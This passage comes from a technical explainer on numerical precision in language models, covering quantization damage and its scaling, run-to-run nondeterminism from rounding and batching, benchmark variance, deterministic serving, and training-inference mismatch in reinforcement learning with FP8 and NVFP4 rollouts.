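A proper test would randomly assign long coding tasks to the FP8 and NVFP4 versions without telling users which one they had. Both versions would need the same serving software and KV cache format, and the faster one would be slowed to match the other so that users couldn't guess which they had. Adding a version of GLM-5.2 with QAT would test the company's explanation. If one version solved a task and the other failed it 20% of the time, it would take about 685 tasks to show that their success rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, which is more tasks than SWE-Bench Verified contains.

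### Do models trained on more data lose more?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that post-training quantization does more harm to models trained on more data. They fitted the increase in loss with a formula of the form

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_P}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits after conversion. The other constants are positive, so the damage grows with the amount of data, shrinks with the size of the model, and falls exponentially as bits are added. A likely reason is that a model trained for longer packs more information into each weight, which leaves less room for error.

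According to the formula, more data improves the original model less and less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Beyond some point, extra training therefore makes the converted model worse, even though the original is still improving. The experiments were far smaller than today's training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 26 billion tokens. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), Ouyang and colleagues reported the same pattern after quantizing more than 1,500 checkpoints.

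Later work points to the learning rate instead. Later checkpoints in a training run have been trained on more data, but the learning rate has usually fallen too. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) followed open models of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Quantization error rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall, largely regardless of how many tokens the model had been trained on. In their own training runs, better training settings could reduce the damage without using less data.

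If data is the cause, a developer who plans to ship a 4-bit model should train a larger model on fewer tokens, whereas if the learning rate is the cause, the developer can keep the data and change the schedule. The later study is a reason not to extend the 2024 formula to models trained on trillions of tokens, because its scale is closer to current practice and it separates the two factors better. Data may still have a smaller effect, and neither explanation has been tested in a similar way on models trained with QAT.

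## Why can one model give different answers on different machines?

A model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has converted its weights and every machine runs it in BF16. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order varies with the hardware, the software and the number of other users.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total in BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 rounds anything between 1 and about 1.0039 down to 1, so adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1. Adding the small numbers together first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives about 1.0078 after rounding.

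- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to the next BF16 value, 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because 1.0016 rounds to 1 and then 1.0027 does too.

In FP32 both orders give the same result here, though the results can differ for other numbers. Chips usually keep running totals in FP32, so changing the order tends to affect only the last bits of a total. But the layer's output is then rounded to BF16. If the total is near the midpoint between two BF16 values, a tiny difference can move the output by a whole BF16 step, and later layers compute with the changed value.

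### What changes the order

A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, by dividing the work among many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to illustrate how batch size affects this division. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits the row between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, it can keep both cores busy by giving them whole rows, so each core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If the numbers are 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003, and each total is rounded to BF16, the first order gives 1.0078 and the second gives 1. One user's result can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

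The number of chips matters too. When several chips share a layer, each computes part of every sum, and they then add up the parts, so four chips group the terms differently from two.

Different GPU models often run different kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The three searches found the same settings for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. The matrix circuits also round intermediate results differently from one chip generation to the next.

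*Fusion*, which combines several operations in one kernel, changes where rounding happens. If $f$ and $g$ are two successive operations and $R$ is rounding to BF16, separate kernels compute the left-hand expression and a fused kernel the right-hand one:

$$R(g(R(f(x)))) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(g(f(x)))$$

Suppose $f$ adds 0.003 to 1 and $g$ multiplies the result by 1.5. Separate kernels round 1.003 to 1 before multiplying, so they return 1.5. A fused kernel keeps 1.003, multiplies it to get 1.5045, and then rounds to 1.5078. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) found that fusion changes where rounding happens in three parts of Qwen models, including the SwiGLU units.

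Some 8-bit servers have another source of variation. If the server computes one FP8 scale for all the activations in a batch, an outlier activation from one user's text changes the rounding for every other user in the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that avoiding this requires fixed scales or a separate scale for each token.

### How a tiny difference changes the text

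At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Servers often pick a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. This removes the random draw, but the choice still depends on the computed probabilities.

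In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two BF16 runs produced the same text up to a certain point. One run then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. From then on, each run computed its probabilities from a different text.

Such close calls are rare, but long answers contain many tokens. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. Typically it was at least 4, which makes the top token more than 50 times as likely as the runner-up, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1. Changing the GPU model shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. A simplified version of their calculation gives the chance $p$ that a given token flips and the chance that an answer of $L$ tokens changes somewhere:

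$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\Delta, \qquad P(\text{different text}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

Here $\Delta$ is the size of the shift and $\rho$ is the share of positions with a near-tie, per unit of gap. The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift in one direction can flip the choice. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.063$, about 0.3% of tokens flip. A 200-token answer then changes 47% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer changes 96% of the time. The full calculation tended to predict about 1.5 times as much divergence as the researchers measured. In their tests, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs.

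Once two answers to the same prompt differ, they rarely match again for long. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request usually matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### One thousand identical requests

In 2025, Horace He tested how often a model's answers differ on a single server and described the results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave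 it as "New York City".

Horace He traced differences between repeated runs mainly to batch size, which varies with the server's load, rather than to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The kernels that generate text normally add numbers in an order that does not depend on timing, and repeating the same BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated runs on identical inputs also matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, kernels and number of chips stayed the same.

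He solved this with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one kernel configuration for every batch. Attention is harder, because long texts are slow to process unless several cores share them. He fixed the size of each core's share instead of the number of shares. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

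With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel.

### How much do benchmark scores move?

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two GPU models, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows how much the results varied on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models write out long reasoning before they answer.

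| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 (points) | In FP16 | In FP32 | Average standard deviation of answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

Reasoning models are more likely to give different answers on different machines because they generate more tokens, each of which could change, and because their two most likely next tokens are often close in probability. The difference in answer length is partly due to the test, which allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048.

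The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME is an extreme case. It equals fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. If two equally good models each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each run once in a randomly chosen setup, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. This is 13 points on AIME and 1.5 on MATH500, so a single greedy run on AIME is weak evidence of which model is better.

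Using FP32 for all the arithmetic nearly removes the variation. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

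More precision makes flips rarer but can't rule them out, because some near-ties are closer than even a small rounding error. Cooper and colleagues found that with LayerCast, up to 0.51% of problems still produced different text on different GPUs. Their own kernels also fix the order of addition and avoid the matrix circuits, which made the linear layers' outputs bit-for-bit identical on all three GPU models. The attention kernels' outputs still differed, and this changed the text of one answer in the whole test.

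On larger tests of short problems, individual results change much more than the average score. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 GSM8K problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Ordinary variation from the server can therefore account for some of the differences between a model's answers and those of its quantized copy.

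A weaker model's answers can vary more. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that between runs with the same instructions, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% and up to 9.8% of results changed. On classification tasks with short answers, at most 1.5% changed.

Some setups produce no visible differences. *WinDOM* (2026) reports that three greedy runs of one model on different H100s each got exactly 278 of 510 tasks right. Differences can also come from the prompt. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that running a test over two days could change up to 37.6% of the answers that would otherwise have matched. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the date in the prompt affected Llama 3.1's accuracy slightly more than batch size, number format or GPU model did.

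### What repeated runs can settle

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single greedy run. Otherwise, they recommend sampling several answers at random and reporting the average with error bars. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME, the standard deviation between BF16 setups was 1.72 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.37 when they averaged 64. The FP32 figure for 64 runs was higher, at 0.74, so most of the remaining variation probably came from random sampling rather than rounding.

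Repeated runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. For $n$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in success rates between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that unlimited repetition would narrow the error bars by only 2% to 23%. Repetition helps more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

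Deterministic software makes a score repeatable, but the score still depends partly on an arbitrary choice of kernels. With Xin and colleagues' system, the Qwen model scored 93.48% on GSM8K in one fixed configuration and 94.16% in another. Repeating either test gives the same number every time, but the error bars should still be as wide as they would be without deterministic software.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

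Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, added optional deterministic modes within a year of He's experiment. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes give identical logits when the batch changes and when the server splits a prompt differently, reuses cached text, or reads a text all at once instead of generating it token by token.

With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, and so did SGLang's with one attention kernel. With another, SGLang's results matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in all four kinds of test. Qin and colleagues' own system, which comes with a computer-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the standard modes.

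Slower inference has limited the use of deterministic modes. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, throughput for the whole batch fell to 415 tokens per second. In January 2026, they described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

Newer methods slow inference less. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, so that fast standard kernels always add numbers in the same order. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck it in fixed-size pieces and redo any part that differs. Xin and colleagues keep fast kernels but select them independently of the batch. They measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token with this method, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in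 deterministic modes.

DeepSeek built batch invariance into its training and inference software. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, one attention kernel processes each text on a single core. A second kernel divides a text among several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library, and reports negligible overhead for attention and no loss of speed in most matrix multiplications. The slowdown may be larger in other software for the same model. In *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, LMSYS reports that deterministic operations reduce the throughput of its training software by 10% to 15%.

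These guarantees usually hold only for one GPU model, software version and number of chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the restriction on the number of chips by adding numbers in pairs, in a fixed tree order, both within each chip and between chips. To get identical answers from a hosted model, users also need the provider to keep the rest of the setup unchanged.

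## How does a numerical mismatch upset reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses, called *rollouts*, to each problem. A checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the rollouts takes most of the time. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 80% of each training step. Developers therefore generate them with a fast serving program, such as vLLM or SGLang, called the *sampler*. A second program, the *trainer*, computes the gradients, updates the weights and sends the sampler a new copy of them.

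The trainer also recomputes the probability of every token in a rollout. With the same weights, its probabilities should equal the sampler's, but they differ because the two programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points. Because of this *training-inference mismatch*, the trainer trains the model on text that a slightly different model generated. Using one program for both jobs would avoid the problem, but a sampler generates one token at a time while a trainer processes whole responses at once, so code that is fast for one job is usually slow for the other.

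### Where the bias enters

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trainer computes for a response $y$, and $\mu(y)$ for the sampler's. Training tries to raise the average reward under $\pi$, and the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Here $A(y)$ is the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same problem. No program can go through every possible response, so the trainer averages $A\,\nabla \log \pi$ over the rollouts it has. But those come from $\mu$, which adds an error of

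$$\sum_y \big(\mu(y)-\pi(y)\big)\,A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Like rounding bias, this error does not shrink with more rollouts.

Suppose the model is on its way to a correct answer and can continue with "so" or "thus". Both words work equally well and have an advantage of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, while the sampler gives "so" 52% and "thus" 48%. Every "so" in the rollouts pushes the logit for "so" up by 0.5, and every "thus" pushes it down by 0.5. These pushes would cancel on average if the rollouts followed the trainer's probabilities, but the sampler's probabilities leave an average push of 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. Training therefore makes "so" more likely even though it is no better than "thus". If the sampler's rounding still favours "so" after the next update, the push continues.

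Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this effect *drift* in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's on paths that tend to end well, but pushes the two sets of probabilities apart after a mistake, when both words have a negative advantage.

Small differences also multiply over a long response. Ke and colleagues measured the mismatch in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that ran in BF16 in both programs. The trainer's log-probability was higher than the sampler's for some tokens and lower for others, but on average it was 0.00065 lower. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 0.65, which makes the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's about 1/2 for a typical response. Over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 6.5, and the ratio is about 1/700.

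### Correcting with importance weights

*Importance sampling* is the standard remedy. It multiplies each response's gradient by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, so a response that the sampler produces twice as often as it should counts half as much. This removes the bias but can make the gradient very noisy. If the log ratios in the 10,000-token example were normally distributed, about 96% of responses would have a weight below 1 and one in a thousand would have a weight above 100, so a handful of responses would dominate each update.

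Yao and colleagues proposed a less noisy version in 2025, *truncated importance sampling* (TIS). It weights each token separately and caps the weight at a constant $C$:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid y_{<t})},\; C\right)$$

If weights are capped at 2, a token with a probability of 0.03 in the trainer and 0.01 in the sampler gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. The cap brings back some bias, and weighting tokens separately also adds bias because it ignores how often the sampler reaches the preceding text. Another version computes one ratio for the whole response and discards responses whose ratio is too high.

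Qi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of its initial attempts. A sound method should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%. The baseline was GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others to the same problem. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, but it measures that movement against an earlier version of the trainer, so it cannot detect the sampler's error.

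| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16, no correction | 73% or 84%, depending on the software | collapsed early |
| GRPO in BF16 with TIS | 82% or 88% | collapsed later |
| GRPO in BF16, discarding whole responses | 95% | stable but slow |
| Uncapped importance sampling in FP16 | 99% | stable |

The corrections to GRPO need an extra forward pass, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. They also leave what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap, because even a perfect correction finds the best weights for the trainer's arithmetic, while the deployed model runs with the sampler's arithmetic.

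### FP16 or matched rounding?

Qi and colleagues concluded that BF16 was the root cause. Because FP16 is more precise, slightly different calculations are more likely to round to the same value. Using FP16 in both programs made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Training was more stable and reached higher rewards in every setting they tested, from small models to a 14-billion-parameter dense model and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters. In the 1,460-problem test, FP16 almost eliminated the differences between algorithms.

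The model scored about the same whether it ran in BF16, FP16 or FP32, so FP16 must help by improving the training. However, FP16 can overflow, and it brings back the need for loss scaling. Training in BF16 and sampling in FP32 also prevented collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

Ke and colleagues then showed that training can be stable in BF16. They ran both the sampler and the trainer in two modes. *Compiled* code fuses operations, so it rounds less often than *eager* code, which runs them one by one. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different modes. When the trainer was eager and the sampler compiled, switching the sampler to eager mode made training stable, even though it added rounding.

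They traced the difference to three fused steps: the SwiGLU units, the residual connection with the normalization that follows it, and the *rotary embedding*, which encodes each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Ke and colleagues changed the trainer to round where the compiled sampler does, and measured the average mismatch per token:

| Model | Default (× 10⁻⁴) | Rotary path matched | All three places matched |
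|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 | 3.29 |

These modest reductions were enough to stabilize training. In four Qwen-family models with up to 8 billion parameters, training collapsed under the default setup but stayed stable when only the rotary path was matched. That change made the trainer's calculations take 1% to 2% longer. Training also stayed stable when one program handled both generation and training with no mismatch, which confirms that numerical differences had caused the collapse.

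In Qwen3-1.7B, the rotary change removed only 3.4% of the mismatch, so the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Some errors seem to do much more harm than others. In the attention experiments of Xie and colleagues, for example, the direction of the errors mattered more than their size. Keeping only the SwiGLU results in FP32 increased the mismatch in two of the three models, so more precision does not always bring the programs closer.

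### Updates that never reach the sampler

Gao and Gao found a gap that comparing the trainer with the sampler does not reveal. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001. At that rate, most updates change the FP32 master weights but are too small to change the BF16 copy that the sampler gets. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each step. The sampler was effectively 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

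One experiment isolated the effect using 64 logic puzzles. A sampler with FP32 weights went from 17% to 84% correct after one update, while one with BF16 weights stayed at 19% through three updates.

The usual check does not detect this lag because the trainer also rounds the master weights to BF16 before it multiplies. The trainer and sampler therefore compute with the same outdated copy, and the average absolute difference between their log-probabilities was only about 0.01 per token throughout training. The same difference measured between the master weights and the sampler's copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics problems and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. TIS cannot correct this larger difference because its formula does not include the probabilities that the master weights would give.

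Gao and Gao's remedy, Fair Cast, changes two things:

- The trainer exports the weights with stochastic rounding or error feedback, so that the sampler's copy follows the master weights on average.
- The trainer computes the loss with exactly the copy that the sampler used.

The export takes 22 to 38 milliseconds, while a training step takes at least half a minute.

Neither change works alone. If the sampler gets stochastically rounded weights while the trainer rounds to nearest, the random rounding creates a new mismatch. With error feedback and no change to the loss, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. With stochastic rounding, a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 61% to 13% on school mathematics within 19 steps and began repeating the same token. Changing only the loss makes no difference because the sampler and trainer both still use the outdated copy.

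Gao and Gao compared 25 pairs of runs with matching random seeds. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within a point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On zebra puzzles, which require long chains of deduction, runs with Fair Cast averaged 57%, compared with 33% without it, although one of the four Fair Cast runs dropped to 34% in its last 15 steps. On school mathematics, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points. A 4-billion-parameter model that already solved nearly all of its logic puzzles gained 0.4 points.

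On a task about finding the rule behind lists of numbers, Fair Cast reached 52% accuracy, compared with 67% for ordinary rounding. With Fair Cast, the model soon learned to answer without showing its work, and its answers stopped improving. Ordinary rounding had prevented this by making the sampler lag behind the master weights. When Gao and Gao added a deliberate delay by exporting a running average of the master weights, accuracy rose to 71%. The lag can therefore be useful, but developers cannot control its length with ordinary rounding.

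The lag also affects what developers release. After ordinary training, one set of master weights scored 58.5% on a programming test when exported to BF16 but 16.5% when exported to FP16. The FP16 copy included weight changes too small for BF16 to represent, which the sampler had never used. A developer who ships the FP16 version, or resumes training from the FP32 weights, may get a much worse model than the training curve suggests.

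### Experts that flip

In mixture-of-experts models, the sampler and trainer can also send the same token to different experts. Suppose the router scores two experts at 2.003 and 2.001 in the sampler, and only the higher-scoring one processes the token. A rounding difference of 0.003 in the trainer can reverse their order, so the token passes through different weights.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In the dense model, the differences between the logits from the training and inference programs were all about as small as BF16 rounding would produce. Most differences in the mixture-of-experts model were also small, but a few were very large, especially when the two programs had chosen different experts in many layers.

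Those few tokens make importance weights unstable. Yu and colleagues write a token's weight as

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. In a trained mixture of experts, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. A few extreme tokens can therefore dominate the gradient if nothing caps their weights.

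A fixed cap treats similar errors differently. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 1.2, while one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 2.8. A cap of 2 limits only the unlikely token, although the mismatch between the programs is equally large for both. Yu and colleagues instead set the cap at $1 + \lambda(1-\pi)$, which with $\lambda = 1$ gives caps of 1.1 and 1.9 for these two tokens. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

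*Routing replay*, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents the flips instead of correcting for them. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. Other numerical differences remain. *miniTE* (2026), a study of 4-bit reinforcement learning, compared layers where the sampler and trainer had picked the same experts. The experts' outputs still differed by 4% to 76%, partly because their inputs already differed.

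### Low-bit rollouts

Developers sometimes accept a larger mismatch to save time by running the sampler in 8 or 4 bits, which means converting the weights again after every update. Qiu and colleagues did this in FP8 with an 8-billion-parameter dense model. Its accuracy closely followed that of a BF16 run when they used TIS, but was noticeably worse when they didn't.

The mismatch did more harm with Qwen3-30B-A3B. With FP8 rollouts and BF16 training, it kept growing, and the run crashed at around step 700 despite TIS. With FP8 for both rollouts and training, accuracy stayed close to the BF16 run. Another FP8 run collapsed after about 500 steps because it used E4M3 for gradients as well. Qiu and colleagues found that many gradients in the expert layers exceeded E4M3's range, and they recommend E5M2 for gradients.

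The trainer and sampler can round differently even when they use the same number of bits. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline with FP8 on both sides in which one program rounds its scales to powers of two and the other does not, so the same weight can end up with different values. When the trainer used MXFP8, giving the sampler the same rounded weights made the mismatch 16% smaller than giving it the more precise BF16 weights. Using BF16 in both programs was still 2.5 to 10 times more consistent. Zhang also cites a 688-billion-parameter model that collapsed, despite TIS, when the trainer used MXFP8 and the sampler used another FP8 format.

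Such faults are easy to overlook. Zhang ran into seven while building the software, and five of them produced no error message. In one case, a mistake in matching layer names left a group of the sampler's layers in BF16.

LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* describes a recipe that uses NVFP4 for the expert layers. It depends on several precautions:

- Each token has its own activation scale. With a shared scale, even later tokens, which the sampler has yet to write, could affect a token's rounding in the trainer.
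- The trainer and the sampler round to identical bits.
- The last 15% of the layers stay in BF16, and routing replay is on.
- The backward pass uses BF16 arithmetic, because the useful updates in reinforcement learning are small and rounding noise could drown them out.

With these precautions, the rewards of Qwen3-30B-A3B closely followed those of a BF16 run, although gradients occasionally spiked. The AI company humans& uses the same family of recipes in production.

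*miniTE* trained the same model for longer and tested it on five benchmarks. After about 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.8% with BF16, 54.6% with a standard NVFP4 recipe and 56.4% with miniTE's own. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the scores were 41.1%, 26.7% and 36.7% respectively. The two NVFP4 runs had similar average mismatches but different rewards, so the average mismatch is again a poor guide to how well training will go. Each recipe was run only once, and the standard NVFP4 recipe scored higher than BF16 on a test of following instructions.

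| Source | Rollouts and training | Speed compared with BF16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 8B | FP8 rollouts and KV cache, BF16 training | rollouts 44% faster | accuracy close to BF16 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 30B | FP8 rollouts, BF16 training | rollouts 30–50% faster | crashed in a long run |
| Qiu and colleagues, 30B | FP8 in both | no clear gain in training | accuracy close to BF16 |
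| Zhang, 30B | MXFP8 in both | whole step takes 10.7% less time | too short to judge quality |
| *miniTE*, 30B | NVFP4 experts, BF16 backward pass | trainer 39% faster | 2.5 points below BF16 |

Low precision can also slow training. MXFP8 made training steps 5% longer for an 8-billion-parameter model with short responses, because preparing the numbers takes a fixed time for each small batch. Zhang calculates that MXFP8 saved time only above about 4,500 tokens per batch. In the LMSYS tests, NVFP4 made rollouts faster but training slower.

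Integer formats can work too. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes quantization-aware training for INT4 weights, which let a model of about 1 TB fit on one server for sampling.

Using 4 bits for the backward pass as well is harder. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that NVFP4 training worked with FP8 or BF16 rollouts, but the reward stopped improving when the rollouts used NVFP4 too. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run with 4-bit forward and backward passes throughout. It attributes most of the lost quality to outliers in the sampler's activations, and reports that a small correction for the resulting errors made training possible.

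### Which diagnoses can hold together?

Experiments by Ke and colleagues conflict with the claim that BF16 is the root cause. BF16 makes the mismatch larger, but training in BF16 was stable once the two programs rounded in the same places. Likewise, runs with FP8 in both programs lasted longer than runs with FP8 in one and BF16 in the other. Agreement between the programs seems to matter most. FP16 may still be the most convenient remedy for models that fit its range, because it reduces every rounding difference at once, while Ke and colleagues had to inspect the code to find the important ones.

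Export lag can occur alongside the ordinary mismatch, and it may account for part of FP16's success. FP16 weights can record updates eight times smaller than BF16 weights can, so switching to FP16 also gives the sampler a more up-to-date model. Qi and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but a run that used FP16 arithmetic and rounded the weights to BF16 before each export could. Lag does not always cause collapse. Ke and colleagues used the same learning rate as Gao and Gao and kept training stable without an unbiased export.

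Lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller, which gives errors less chance to compound but leaves more updates too small to change the sampler's weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026), cited by Ke and colleagues, treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and lowers the learning rate when response lengths suggest that training is about to become unstable. Gao and Gao estimate that at a learning rate of 0.0000003, only 0.13% of the sampler's weights would change per step.

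Li and colleagues offer a way to tell some of these problems apart. They consider samplers that keep using old weights for several steps, as many systems do to save time, and split the difference in a token's log-probability into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}$$

The first term on the right is the *policy lag*, which grows as the trainer moves away from the old weights. The second is the numerical difference between the programs at the same weights, which stayed roughly constant during training. The comparison of remedies used a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on number puzzles, with either an FP8 sampler that had current weights or a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights. One remedy was *score centering*, which subtracts the drift from each update. In the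 example with "so" and "thus", it would remove the unwanted push of 0.02.

| Correction | Accuracy with an FP8 sampler | Accuracy with an outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with an up-to-date BF16 sampler reached 46.5%. Score centering alone was enough for the numerical error but not for the lag, so a remedy that works in one system can fail in another. Li and colleagues measure lag only between versions of the weights that the trainer uses, which are normally its master weights rounded to BF16. Their split would therefore not reveal the export lag that Gao and Gao found.

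Most of these results come from Qwen models on mathematics or puzzles, with one to four runs per setting. Li and colleagues trained for 40 steps, Zhang for at most 60, and Gao and Gao mostly for 150. The two FP8 failures that Qiu and colleagues saw came after about 500 and 700 steps, so they would not have appeared in shorter runs. No published experiment compares FP16, matched rounding and Fair Cast on the same large model, and a developer would need that comparison to choose between them.

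## Does a quantized model keep the safety behaviour of the original?

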